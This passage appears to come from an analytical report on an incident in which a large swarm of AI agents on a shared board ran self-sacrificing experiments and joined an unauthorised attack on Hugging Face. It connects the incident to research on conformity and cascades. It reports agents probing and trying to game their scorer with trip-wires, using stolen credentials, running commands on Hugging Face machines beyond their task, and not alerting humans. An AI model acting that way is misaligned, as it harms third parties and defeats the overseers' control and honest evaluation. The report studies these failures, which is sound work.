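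Division of labour is therefore a good explanation for why coordinators appeared and why agents found them useful, but a weaker one for why any particular agent complied. Cursor's workers took tasks from planners because Cursor had designed them to, but nobody had told the July agents to take tasks from PHASEONE[big].

### Requests that resemble instructions

A language model receives its task, the contents of a file and a message from another agent all as text, and it has to learn in training which of these to treat as an instruction. Because the internal model was trained to collaborate, a clearly worded assignment may have been enough to make it start working.

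The agent that trusted FreshX's signature without checking it may have acted out of respect for FreshX or because the message told it to run something. Its reasoning doesn't show which.

Some agents, however, kept track of where their instructions came from. One noted that its task didn't ask the agents to help each other. Others signed their messages or checked signatures, which would have been pointless if they had given every order equal weight.

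Refusals would be the best evidence of whether agents defer to rank. If agents often turned down poor assignments from coordinators, they would be unlikely to be simply obeying. If they refused orders from strangers but accepted them from coordinators, rank would matter. Wijk and colleagues report how many assignments PHASEONE[big] sent and how far some of them travelled, but not how many agents declined. An experiment could test this by sending agents the same assignment under a coordinator's name and under an unknown one, and by varying whether the job was worth doing.

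## Pressure to risk one's own task for the group

Most assignments on the July board used up some of an agent's budget. A few, which Wijk and colleagues call self-risking experiments, were tests that might also make the agent running them fail its own task, while the other agents learned something. Progress on all the board's large projects often depended on agents' willingness to run these experiments.

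### Tests an agent might not survive

An agent's run ends when it submits its answer, before the scorer starts. 49903 therefore could not have learned anything from the script it thought of leaving behind, which the investigators call a trip-wire. A trip-wire would be useless to an agent working alone, but its report on the board could reach hundreds of agents that had not submitted yet.

The board's main projects raised four questions that were dangerous to answer:

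| Question | Test | Danger to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| How does the scorer run? | Submit an answer and leave a trip-wire | A faulty trip-wire could interrupt the scoring |
| If a target program goes down, will the system load the agents' easier version? | Take down one's own target | With no replacement, there would be nothing left to attack |
| Can an agent force its environment to return to an earlier state? | Crash it on purpose | The crash could be permanent |
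| Does a new way of faking tool results work? | Try it on one's own tools | The agent could lose its tools or crash |

An agent that crashed could still teach the others something if they were watching. On the evening of 9 July, several volunteers were testing what happened when they put far too much text into a tool's result. They all stopped posting, and an agent called ARVO66040 warned the others to end the experiment. Seven agents had stopped running in the five minutes before the warning, while no other five-minute period in the surrounding 16 hours had more than four. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to confirm that the seven had crashed themselves. If they had, the group lost several runs to learn something it could have learned from one.

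The best-documented loss came from an attempt to force a reset. Agent 10147 had reported that its environment had crashed and come back, apparently with its target working again. Some of the agents that hoped to swap in easier targets then tried to cause a reset on purpose. Agent 62370 urged agent 53927 to volunteer. It told 53927 to make a backup and announce its exact method first, warned that the attempt would risk 53927's small remaining budget, and promised that others would watch the board.

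Agent 53927 accepted and said it would report back, but it never did. Its transcript ends right after the experiment. Over the next ten minutes, the other agents expressed concern, then warned that the loss was permanent and that nobody should repeat the test. They were much more careful about forcing resets after that.

### Choosing whom to ask

Some volunteers needed no persuading. One agent noted that it would never see the evidence from its trip-wire but that leaving the script "would be altruistic". Another considered what would happen if its attack succeeded, saw that the information would come too late to help it, and added the script anyway. (A few set off their own trip-wires by accident and apologised to the board for the false alarm.)

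The recruiters later looked for agents that were close to running out of budget. An agent with only hours left would have to submit soon anyway, so the group would lose little labour. Poisoned agents were the other obvious candidates, since they expected to fail.

Agents also tried to protect those with better prospects, who had more left to lose. DUPB, which was not poisoned, asked whether it could use a new method of faking tool results to stage the capture of its flag. The agent that had published the method said it could, but told DUPB to practise on something harmless first. A failed attempt might have shown DUPB its calculated flag, and the other agent considered a clean record "more valuable".

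### Agents that agreed

One agent was considering whether to take down its own target to see if the easier version would replace it. The agent authorising the test told it to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath", a video-game term for losing a character for good. The first agent believed it was poisoned, reasoning that the scorer might reject its result even if it later broke into the target properly, and that it could not fix this. It also noted that the team was asking for the test, and decided to run it.

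The agent expected to lose its last chance at the task. Nothing in the quoted reasoning suggests that it also wanted to keep running for its own sake.

EARLY[big] was a less likely recruit because it had a very large budget left. Other agents wanted it to submit early with an ambitious trip-wire, targeted using what URI23816B had revealed about the scorer. EARLY[big] was poisoned but still worried that this was a bad trade. It wrote that sacrificing itself would help the team, "but forfeits our chance?" The others told it to "SACRIFICE_FINAL_NOW", and it agreed, writing "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Wijk and colleagues found this case late in their investigation and could not determine how the experiment went.

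EARLY[big]'s conclusion left out work that the group would also lose. Even if its own task was hopeless, an agent with that much budget could have kept working for the others for a long time.

KAM1196A, the agent that reasoned about obeying the collective, needed the most pressure. It had promised to run an experiment, then tried to delay it by two hours. Another agent, ARVO36861B, replied in one message that KAM1196A was poisoned, so there was "NO scoring value loss", that the information "saves hundreds", and that KAM1196A should keep its promise ("please honor commit").

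KAM1196A's reply to itself was unusually divided. It wrote that its gut feeling was against throwing away its remaining budget, but that continuity and fairness were reasons to go. It added that the information was valuable to many agents and that being poisoned made its own task worth less. It decided to keep the promise, though Wijk and colleagues did not confirm that it went through with the experiment.

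It is also unclear what the experiment was. Wijk and colleagues describe it as an attempt to take down a target. But in their reconstruction of the message, ARVO36861B asked for a "true final" with a wrong dummy in place of the calculated flag. That sounds more like submitting a deliberately wrong answer to see how the scorer reacted. ARVO36861B shares a number with 36861, one of the agents that PHASEONE[big] had put in charge of the trip-wires, so it may have been the same agent or one with the same task.

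The clearest sign of a norm in any of these cases is the complaint made when another agent failed to do what ARVO36861B expected. But ARVO36861B was objecting to a broken promise, so its complaint is weaker evidence that agents thought they owed the group a sacrifice even without a promise.

### An agent that backed out

As its own submission approached, 49903 prepared a more ambitious trip-wire than the early ones. Its plan seems to have included a simple way to interfere with the scoring, which might have made the calculated flag unnecessary.

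The agent was more than 90% confident in the evidence for the calculated flag. It estimated that the interference would help in less than 5% of cases and had perhaps a more than 20% chance of spoiling the agent's own submission. It deleted the trip-wire minutes before submitting.

In the quoted reasoning, 49903 discusses its own chances but not how many agents might benefit. Wijk and colleagues don't mention anyone pressing it to continue or complaining afterwards. An agent could apparently think of a risky experiment, watch others run it and decline to run its own.

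### When accepting makes sense

A simple rule can describe these choices. An agent that cares somewhat about its peers should accept if

An agent that gives weight to its peers' success has reason to risk its own task when the expected benefit to them, scaled by that weight, exceeds its own expected loss: (weight on a peer's success) × (peers helped) × (chance of learning something) × (gain per peer) > (chance of ruin) × (own chance of passing).

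The weight is 1 if the agent cares as much about a peer's task as about its own, and 0 if it doesn't care about the peer's task at all. The gain per peer is the increase in each peer's chance of passing if the test works. The chance of ruin is the chance that the test makes the agent fail when it would otherwise have passed.

Suppose a test has a 0.1 chance of producing something useful to 300 peers, which would raise each peer's chance of passing by 0.01. On average, the test would add 300 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.3 passes to the group, but suppose it also has a 0.8 chance of ruining the tester's own task. These numbers are invented, because nobody has measured any of them for the July agents.

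An agent with a 0.5 chance of passing gives up 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 of a pass if it accepts. It should accept only if its weight on a peer's success is above 0.4 / 0.3, or 1.33, which means caring more about the peer's task than its own. An agent that thinks its chance is only 0.02 gives up 0.016 of a pass and needs a weight above 0.053, so it could value its own task 18 times as much as the peer's and still accept.

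The table shows the weight an agent needs for different numbers of peers:

| Own chance of passing | 30 peers | 300 peers | 1,000 peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 25.3 | 2.53 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 13.3 | 1.33 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 2.67 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| 0.02 | 0.53 | 0.053 | 0.016 |

A recruiter moves an agent down the table by persuading it that it is poisoned, and to the right by telling it that the test will save hundreds. Neither tactic requires making the agent kinder. Appealing to a promise works differently because the rule doesn't account for promises. The promise gives the agent a reason to accept even if the numbers favor refusing.

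Some of the agents did reason roughly like this. KAM1196A wrote that the "rational expected aggregate" was to sacrifice, and 49903 listed percentages. This reasoning also fits with *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), which compared how language models choose between risky options. Reasoning models tended towards the option with the highest expected payoff, while conversational models were more easily swayed by how the researchers presented the options. However, those models were choosing for themselves, and an agent can be very good at calculating expected values while giving no weight to its peers.

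### What the poisoned agents were giving up

OpenAI had apparently not switched on the check that the agents feared, so a poisoned agent's true chance of passing was closer to the table's top row than its bottom one. With 300 peers, an agent with a 0.95 chance needs a weight of 2.53, nearly fifty times the 0.053 that a poisoned agent might have thought was enough. ARVO36861B told KAM1196A that it had nothing to lose, but it probably still had a high chance of passing.

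The mistake also distorted the other side of the rule, the benefit to peers. Peers who had calculated their own flags could have passed without help, so a way past the imaginary check would have made almost no difference to them.

The recruiters ideally wanted a trip-wire to report whether the tester had passed or failed. The most useful test available, which required no sacrifice, was for an agent to submit the flag it had calculated. If the others had learned that it passed, they could all have done the same. If ARVO36861B did ask KAM1196A for a deliberately wrong answer, it was asking KAM1196A to avoid that test.

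The agents were unlikely to discover their mistake by accident. Any agent that submitted its calculated flag would have stopped running before it could tell the others that it had passed, so the agents still on the board were those that had not submitted theirs.

Talking more would not necessarily have helped. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) models how groups of language models come to reject or keep a wrong majority answer. Let γ be the net rate at which agents correct themselves after seeing dissent, and *a* the rate at which they come to believe an answer because they have stated it. Discussion can overturn a wrong majority only if the share of dissent that agents keep to themselves is below

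γ / (γ + *a*).

In another invented example, both rates are 0.2 and the limit is 0.5. If *a* rises to 0.6, the limit falls to 0.25, so the group can tolerate much less silence. When the researchers turned reasoning off, discussion helped more, because reasoning had raised *a* and made agents less willing to reconsider a minority answer.

The July agents reasoned at length and kept repeating that the scorer was strict, so the model would predict trouble. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) adds that models are more likely to go along with a wrong answer when agents from their own group agree on it. But both studies concern questions that some agent can answer correctly. On the board, everything the agents could read about the scorer pointed to the wrong answer, so a dissenter would have needed a lucky guess or a successful test.

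### Asking one agent by name

A group can fail to get a volunteer even if every member would rather volunteer than see nobody do it. In the volunteer's dilemma, one person's contribution is enough for everyone, so each member hopes that somebody else will volunteer.

In the version in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), all players choose at the same time whether to volunteer. A volunteer gets $0. A player that doesn't volunteer gets $1 if someone else does and loses $5 if nobody does. If everyone volunteers with the same probability, the game is in equilibrium when the chance that no other player volunteers is 1/6. Not volunteering then has a 5/6 chance of gaining $1 and a 1/6 chance of losing $5, which averages $0, the same as volunteering.

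| Players | Chance that each one volunteers | Chance that nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 36% | 10.6% |
| 300 | 0.6% | 16.6% |

In theory, as the group grows, each player is more likely to leave the job to the others, and the chance that nobody does it rises. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), which treats gathering information as a contribution of this kind, notes that in experiments, people in larger groups do volunteer less, but larger groups usually aren't more likely to end up without a volunteer.

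A recruiter can avoid the problem by asking a particular agent. Once 62370 had picked 53927, 53927 had less reason to assume that another agent would run the test. This may be why trip-wire research revived after PHASEONE[big] assigned recruiters, although the recruiters also had more agents to ask after new ones arrived on 10 and 11 July.

### Altruism, habit and promises

*The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) compares the July agents with people in disasters and calls the experiments altruistic self-sacrifice, meaning that they helped a collective of strangers to the participant's own detriment. The term describes the effect well but is too generous about the motives of the poisoned agents, which thought they were giving up very little. The agent that left a trip-wire in case its attack succeeded is a better example of altruistic self-sacrifice.

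The agents' low expectations for their own scores also explain part of a puzzle raised in *Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score in training, so it is strange that a model trained this way would give up its score. But an agent that believes it has already lost its score isn't giving up a reward to help its peers. OpenAI's training for collaboration is an obvious candidate explanation for why it helped at all.

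Another LessWrong post, *Self sacrifice in an AI agent swarm is individually rational*, claims in its title that the sacrifices served the agents' own interests. A commenter objected that the agents could not hold one another to agreements, and that an agent facing permadeath could not expect the others to repay it later. The commenter is right about repayment. The commenter also pointed out that whether an act is "altruistic" or "self-interested" depends on what the agent counts as itself.

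Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, study whether models consider the interests of other agents for those agents' own sake. They also say it is unclear whether this motivated the July agents. An agent that thought of the whole swarm as itself would have been acting in its own interest when it helped the others.

EARLY[big]'s reasoning counts against this in at least one case. It used "we" and "our" throughout to mean itself rather than a collective, since it weighed what "we" would lose against what the "team" would gain. KAM1196A likewise compared the value to many agents with the value to itself.

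The experiments by Cassel and colleagues also support the idea that an agent's willingness to help depends on what it must give up. Claude Opus 4.8 showed more regard for other agents when helping them took less away from its own work. In one test, an agent had just enough time on a shared computer system to finish its jobs before a deadline, and a second agent could do nothing unless the first gave up some of its place in the queue. xAI's Grok 4.3 did this most readily, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, although GPT-5.5 showed the least regard across all the tests. GPT-5.5 was more inclined to share resources than to comfort other agents. The agents on the July board were also from OpenAI and also helped mainly with work, but they were different models, so the resemblance may mean little.

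A tight budget can either discourage or encourage sacrifice. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents could do favours for another agent while completing their own tasks. With 15 turns per task, the favour rate was 86%. It fell to 43% with eight turns and to zero with four, while the agents completed 98% of their own tasks. When the researchers told the agents to help where possible, the rate with four turns rose to 87%, so they had been able to help all along.

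The decision rule accounts for both this result and the recruiters' preference for agents with little budget left, though the two seem to conflict. The agents in the experiment were very likely to succeed, and helping used up turns they needed. Most of the agents on the board were already stuck, and for them a small budget was one more reason to think they would fail anyway.

Not every contribution results from such a calculation. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) had language models play a game in which a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. When the researchers scripted the other players so that any contribution would leave the model worse off, every model still contributed, although the sensible choice was to contribute nothing. Two kept contributing after the outcome was settled. Some of the July volunteers may also have helped out of habit and found reasons afterwards.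 The rule fits better where an agent hesitated or refused, because a fixed habit of helping would not explain why 49903 backed out.

The effect of promises is the hardest part to assess. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* found that leading models easily break public promises when it benefits them, whereas KAM1196A decided to keep one that it plainly regretted. But the rules of the paper's games gave each player the goal of maximising its own payout, while KAM1196A had other agents depending on it, one of which reminded it of its commitment. KAM1196A also had two further arguments for going ahead, so the promise may have made little difference.

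### Risk-taking in groups

In 1961, James Stoner found that groups tended to choose riskier options after discussion than their members had chosen alone. This became known as the risky shift. Psychologists later found that discussion could also make groups more cautious, and came to see both results as group polarization, in which discussion pushes people further in the direction they already favoured. *The Empty Chair* (2025) notes that researchers have also observed polarization in jury decisions and negotiation, and that a well-structured discussion can prevent it.

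Language models don't reliably show the same effect. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) measured how far discussion moved the opinions of groups of agents in 24 set-ups. The average shift was −0.09 points, so there was no general move towards the extreme that the group had favoured. The shifts had a standard deviation of 0.56 across set-ups, and one way of wording the agents' profiles gave a shift of −0.44. Pressure to conform lowered the shift by a further 0.23 points.

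Prompts can also easily change an individual agent's attitude to risk. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) used a foraging task in which agents weighed reward against the danger of capture, first alone and then in pairs. Llama-3.3-70B was more cautious than people. With personas added to its prompts, it took more risks than people and was captured more often, but half of those personas were risk-takers. If a study finds that groups of agents are bold or timid, the result may therefore reflect the study's prompts.

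The closest match to the recruiters' argument comes from research on moral dilemmas. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) had groups of three models discuss such dilemmas and then reflect privately. The groups were more willing than single models to accept a harm if it led to a greater total benefit. "Saves hundreds" also appeals to total benefit, but in July the agent that had to accept the argument was the one that would be harmed.

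Who applies the pressure may also matter. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026) had models act as an auditor making estimates. The models changed their estimates under pressure from the partner in charge, peers and a reviewer at another firm. Pressure from the client's finance chief changed the estimates in only a few settings. If the July agents responded similarly, a fellow agent such as ARVO36861B could have persuaded them without holding any rank.

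EARLY[big] and KAM1196A both moved towards risk after others pressed them, which looks like a risky shift. Yet discussion on the board could also encourage caution. The agents warned each other off after 53927 disappeared, and DUPB's question got it a warning instead of an invitation. A simpler explanation for the pressure is that one agent took the risk while the others got the information. The agents urging EARLY[big] to submit could learn something whether it passed or failed, without risking their own tasks. Stoner's subjects, by contrast, were settling on a choice together.

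## Joining an attack that others had joined

KAM1196A needed several arguments before it agreed to risk its own task. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have needed much less persuading, and within a few hours hundreds of them dropped other work to take part.

Wijk and colleagues tracked 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. About 20% of them were involved when another agent confirmed 38148c's method of getting private files. Participation began to climb quickly at about 06:00 on 11 July, and the most agents joined between 08:00 and 09:00. The share eventually passed 90%. Agents that first discovered the board during the attack also joined very quickly.

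At least 480 of the 533 agents (more than 90%) joined the attack, so no more than about 220 of the 700 attackers came from outside this group. Of all 1,200 agents that ever used the board, only 58% joined, probably because many had stopped running before the attack began.

The AI search behind the total of 700 counted anything clearly useful to the attack, such as looking for exposed Hugging Face credentials, so some of the 700 may never have broken into anything. Some of the 533 may have taken part only briefly. Still, at 16:00, about 90% of the messages on the board that an AI classifier rated as very important were related to the attack.

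### Reasons for joining

Besides assignments, the AI system that read the transcripts of 100 agents from the busiest hour recorded six other kinds of reason:

| Reason | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or other agents' records | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment, or a division of labour | 25 |
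| Resetting a target program | 25 |
| Helping peers, strengthening the collective, or reciprocity | 21 |

The labels add up to 367, so the average agent had almost four reasons. At least 86 agents must have wanted both information about the scorer and solutions or records. When the AI system picked one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators barely checked these labels and think the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

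Only 21 agents mentioned helping others, which seems low for such a generous group. Agents looking for information about the scorer were already helping the rest, though, and may not have thought to mention it. Many agents had no clear idea of how the attack would help. JAN183411, which later became one of the attack's coordinators, reasoned that even records of failed attempts might contain something new, and that it had enough budget to "help broader ecosystem".

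No label on the list covers agents that joined because others had. If an agent did join for that reason, the AI system had to classify it under a different one, and the agent may not have mentioned the others at all. The table therefore doesn't show how common imitation was.

### Thresholds

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how a crowd can form even if almost nobody in it is willing to go first. In his model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must already be taking part before that person joins.

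In his best-known example, 100 people are standing in a square, and their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The first person starts a riot alone. The second joins because one person is rioting, the third because two are, and eventually all 100 riot. If the person whose threshold is 1 is replaced by somebody whose threshold is 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody else has a threshold low enough to follow. A newspaper would report a riot in the first case and a lone vandal in the second, even though the two crowds are almost identical.

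Copies of one model might have similar thresholds, which would make their behaviour even more abrupt. If every agent joined once it saw 100 others taking part, nobody else would join in response to the first 99 participants, but all the remaining agents would join once there were 100. The July agents' thresholds would have varied somewhat, though, because the agents had different tasks and budgets and had read different messages.

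### Information cascades

Granovetter's model does not explain why people have the thresholds they do. One possible reason is that other people's choices reveal something about what those people know. The economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch worked out the consequences of this idea in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992).

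Suppose agents decide one after another whether to join a project that has an even chance of being worthwhile. Each has a private hint that is right 70% of the time. Each can see what earlier agents chose, but not their hints. If the evidence is exactly balanced, an agent follows its own hint.

If the first two agents join, the third can work out that both had favourable hints. Suppose its own hint is unfavourable. The chance that the project is worthwhile is then

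(0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7) = 0.7.

The third agent should therefore join regardless of its own hint. The fourth agent learns nothing new from that choice, so it is in the same position and also joins, as does every agent after it. In this pattern, called an information cascade, hundreds of agents may join on the evidence of only two hints.

If the project is worthless, there is a 9% chance that the first two agents both get misleading hints and a 49% chance that both correctly stay out. Otherwise they split, their evidence cancels out, and the next two agents start afresh. The whole group therefore joins a worthless project in 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49), or about 16%, of cases. If 500 agents could pool their hints, they would almost never make this mistake.

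A cascade can only form if agents see each other's choices but not the evidence for them. On the board, they could often see both. Agents could tell whether 38148c's method worked by checking whether it returned private files, and another agent had reproduced it and posted the result. A cascade about whether the method worked was therefore unlikely.

Nobody knew, however, whether the files would reveal anything about the scorer, and an agent could easily have taken the rush to join as a sign that somebody had good reason to expect they would. The attack produced little that helped with the scorer. That result fits a mistaken cascade, but it also fits a reasonable gamble that failed.

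### Imitation or a shared response

In a hypothetical group of 100 agents, 20 are already taking part in an attack. Another 30 join when they notice that at least 20 are involved, 40 more join when they notice at least 50, and the remaining ten never join. Participation grows from 20 to 50 to 90.

In the second version, the agents don't care how many others are involved. Seventy of the remaining agents want a method that works, and someone posts one. Thirty of them read the message and join in the first hour, and 40 do so in the second, so participation again goes from 20 to 50 to 90.

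When the members of a group behave alike, the group may be influencing them, or they may be similar and facing the same situation. In 1993 the economist Charles Manski called the difficulty of telling these explanations apart the reflection problem. The July agents were very similar. Most were copies of one model, and they had the same goal and read the same news.

Messages on the board also combined both kinds of influence. When an agent posted that it had reproduced 38148c's method, readers learned that the method worked and that one more agent had joined. No agent posted one of these facts without the other, so the record doesn't show which of them influenced readers.

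Some evidence suggests that numbers alone were not enough to persuade agents to join. About 107 of the 533 agents (20%) took part early, and the rest did not follow until the method was confirmed. MARB051, which organised the early effort, reasoned without a crowd's influence that the discovery was more important than the project it was working on.

But one agent explicitly cited other agents' participation as a reason. It noted that attacking outside infrastructure went beyond its task, then added: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." So the discovery probably started the rush, and imitation may have added to it, though how much is unknown.

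### Experiments with a unanimous majority

Most research on conformity starts from Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s. A volunteer said which of three lines was as long as a fourth, after one or more actors had given the wrong answer. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* reports that volunteers made errors 2.8% of the time with one actor, 12.8% with two and 33.3% with three. Using more than three actors did not raise the error rate further.

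A volunteer may go along with a majority because they treat the others' answers as evidence about the truth (informational influence), or because they want to fit in, even if the answer looks wrong to them (normative influence).

Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, adapted Asch's design for language models in a benchmark called BenchForm. It has 3,299 multiple-choice questions, most requiring several steps of reasoning. A model answers each question alone, then answers it again in a group, after six other agents have all given the same answer. The conformity rate is the share of questions the model answered correctly alone that it then gets wrong in the group.

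| What the six agents did | Average conformity rate, five models |
|---|---|
| Gave a wrong answer, with no earlier rounds | 23.5% |
| Were right in earlier rounds, then wrong | 31.3% |
| Were wrong in earlier rounds, then right | 47.2% |

In the last row, the models made mistakes because they had learned to distrust agents that were now correct. A group's past record can therefore matter more than its present answer. This may have helped 38148c, whose credentials had worked the day before it announced its method. (The five models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates themselves are mostly of historical interest. They also vary a lot, from 10.0% for Llama 3.1-405B to 39.7% for Gemma 2 in the first row.)

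Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six recent models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. They asked each model 100 times to fill in the missing word in a sentence, to measure which words it favoured and how strongly. They then asked it 100 times to choose from two suitable words and two unsuitable ones. Finally, they repeated the question and told the model that one, two, five or ten other participants had chosen the suitable word it favoured less.

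The effect depended on how plausible that word was:

| Word chosen by the other participants | Average increase with ten participants |
|---|---|
| A word the model often wrote itself | 49 points |
| A new word, close in meaning to its favourite | 30 points |
| A new word, somewhat different in meaning | 24 points |
| A new word, very different in meaning | 0 points |

For example, if a model chose a plausible word in 20 of 100 trials when alone, the average increase would raise that to 69. One other participant raised the number by 22 points. Going from five participants to ten changed the averages by less than 3 points.

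Rajasekaran and Vasileiou link the first row to informational influence, because the other agents may have settled a question the model was undecided about. They suggest that the easiest way to sway a model would be in small, plausible steps, each backed by a few agents. The attack on Hugging Face did grow in steps, from using exposed credentials and requesting access to datasets, to reading private files, to running commands on the company's machines.

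But the agents that arrived on 11 July skipped most of those steps and joined quickly. This may be because their task already consisted of attacking software, so attacking a company was a smaller change for them than it would be for an agent writing a spreadsheet.

The early levelling off also fits poorly with the idea that agents were waiting for a larger crowd. If about five peers have almost the full effect, the 107 agents already involved should have been more than enough. The comparison is loose, though, because a model gives up nothing by choosing a word, while an agent had to leave other work to join the attack.

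Models can conform less when they work through a problem. *LLMs Trust Their Own* showed 12 open-weight models the same wrong answer from seven peers. The models switched to it 13.3% of the time, or 6.7% when told to reason first. Without reasoning, the rate was 16.7% when the peers belonged to the model's own group. Group membership affected people far more in a 1990 experiment, where conformity rose from 32% to 58%.

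The July agents reasoned at great length, which might have protected them from simple factual errors of this kind. It would have helped less with questions they had no way to work out, such as what Hugging Face's files contained. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) also warns that these biases may change in settings with real stakes, incomplete information and competing goals.

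### Knowing that the attack was out of scope

Asch's volunteers risked being wrong, but the July agents also had to decide whether to do something they had not been allowed to do. Many of them knew they lacked permission. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had concluded the attack was an intended part of its task. These findings come from scans of only 10 to 30 transcripts at a time, so it is unclear exactly how common such remarks were.

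The doubts seldom changed what an agent did. One agent considered whether a powerful technique was ethical and within its task. Another thought its task might be impossible and kept an attack on outside infrastructure as a backup.

The investigators describe one agent that refused altogether because it considered the attack malicious. It had noticed a Hugging Face account that had uploaded malicious datasets, and guessed that another agent controlled the account and was trying to reach hidden records.

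A second agent obtained a key that could restart or delete Hugging Face's working machines, but decided not to use that power because of the ethical risk. As far as the investigators know, it kept to that decision. It went on exploring with stolen credentials, however, so it objected to causing damage but apparently not to the intrusion itself.

Some agents also objected to particular actions, as 38148C did when it vetoed the email to a dataset's owner. Wijk and colleagues don't mention anyone posting an objection to the attack as a whole. They quote the refusing agent's private reasoning but no message from it. If it said nothing, other agents could not have known that it had refused, since an agent that declines to join looks the same as one busy with something else, and a newcomer would have seen many agents join but none refuse.

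### Cheating beside an honest peer

Speaking up might have made a difference. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* tested this directly.

 This 2026 experiment randomly gave each agent a silent peer, a rule-breaking peer or an honest one, and recorded how often the agent cheated:

| Model | Silent peer | Rule-breaking peer | Honest peer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 62.9% | 66.2% | 55.7% |
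| DeepSeek | 78.3% | 98.3% | 45.0% |
| Qwen | 78.3% | 90.0% | 73.3% |
| Two Claude models | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini cheated in nearly every case, whatever their peer did. The overall averages therefore obscure how much the effect of peers varied by model. The effect was large for DeepSeek, smaller and statistically uncertain for Qwen, and almost absent for models that were already strongly inclined to cheat or to stay honest.

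A small minority of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. If they were as ready to cheat as the model was in this experiment, they didn't need to see other agents cheat first, and the board mattered to them mainly as a source of methods. The same may be true of the internal model that the other agents ran on, but there is no comparable test of it.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) places more emphasis on the group's influence. Identical models behaved differently alone than they did with other agents, although every agent's instructions forbade the cheat. A warning from an honest agent reduced cheating, but once the group's record showed the cheat as accepted, most agents still cheated after a warning.

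A lone dissenter also did little to reduce conformity in *LLMs Trust Their Own*. When one member of a model's own group gave the right answer, the model followed the rest of the group 16.4% of the time, compared with 16.7% without the dissenter. In Asch's experiments, one such dissenter cut people's errors from about 32% to 5.5%.

These results suggest that an objection on the board would have worked only on agents that were still undecided, and best if posted early, before the attack was an established project. By the afternoon of 11 July, it would probably have been too late to persuade most of the agents.

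### No alerts to humans

An agent that disapproved of the attack could also have told a person. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system search all of their roughly 1,300 transcripts for agents that tried to alert humans to the hacking or cheating, or considered it. The search returned ten cases, of which three to six were genuine, less than half a per cent of the transcripts. None of those agents went on to alert a human.

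The search could have missed some attempts to report wrongdoing. But the investigators worried that their AI assistants described the agents too charitably, and an assistant with that bias would be more likely to exaggerate such attempts than to overlook them.

One agent considered reporting some exposed credentials but decided that this wasn't its task. Others saw no way to report what they had found. An agent that had come across what it recognised as a serious breach of Hugging Face wrote, "We can notify? No user." It did decide not to use the secrets it had found. Another was confident that somebody was using a third party's data without permission, and thought that it should stop, but concluded that it could not report this to anyone outside.

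None of these agents looked for a way to make a report. The lack of an obvious channel is a real obstacle for an agent with only a task and a command line. But agents on the board had been ingenious in reaching people who had something they wanted. Some had got onto the internet and asked strangers for access to datasets, and one had email login details and was ready to write to a researcher.

Some agents reported to the board instead. One saw a private key in some logs, presumably exposed by another agent, and posted a call for urgent containment. It treated the board as a reasonable authority to handle the problem, although the attacking agents were among those reading its message.

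## How group behaviour among agents is measured

OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues a copy of the July board and about 1,300 transcripts, and almost every figure for the board comes from these. The board shows what agents posted, but not who read a message or why its author wrote it. The transcripts often show this, but many run to millions of tokens (the fragments of words that language models read and write), and the three investigators had only six days at OpenAI's offices.

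### From raw entries to messages

The copy contained about 20 million files and folders, of which 1.2 million had names beginning with the agents' "zz" prefix. More than a million of these were pieces of files. The investigators' AI assistants used rules that match particular sequences of characters to group the pieces and try to decode them. The assistants identified 5,855 files and decoded 4,489. Decoding is a good check on the rules because unrelated entries are very unlikely to form a working file.

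Other rules sorted messages by how they began. A message counted as coordination if "zz" came directly before a word such as HOLD, CLAIM, PLAN, GO or VETO. From 7 to 13 July, 3,810 messages met this rule. This count includes the messages that agents labelled as coordination, but it probably misses many others, because agents could also coordinate in messages that began differently. When PHASEONE[big] assigned the search for a link between Hugging Face and the target programs, its message began with "zzR_", which the rules treat as a reply. Agent 62370's request that 53927 volunteer for the crash test began with "zzANSWER".

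Even the total is uncertain. The investigators' categories add up to about 70,300 messages besides files, while another of their tables gives 63,363.

The count of 429 signed messages is among the most reliable, because an assistant tested each signature against a published key. The rules also matched 351 reports from trip-wires, but the investigators expect most to be false positives, since an agent that sets off its own trip-wire produces the same kind of message as the scorer.

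A count of norms does not show whether they last, so a good measure has to follow each norm over time. *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of simulated agent communities, used an AI system to record the norms it saw. The system recorded the most norms, 0.63 per community, when agents could not use the artifacts that others left behind. The study interprets this high count as a sign that norms did not last, because agents without a lasting record could not preserve and reapply them.

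### Tracing messages to their authors

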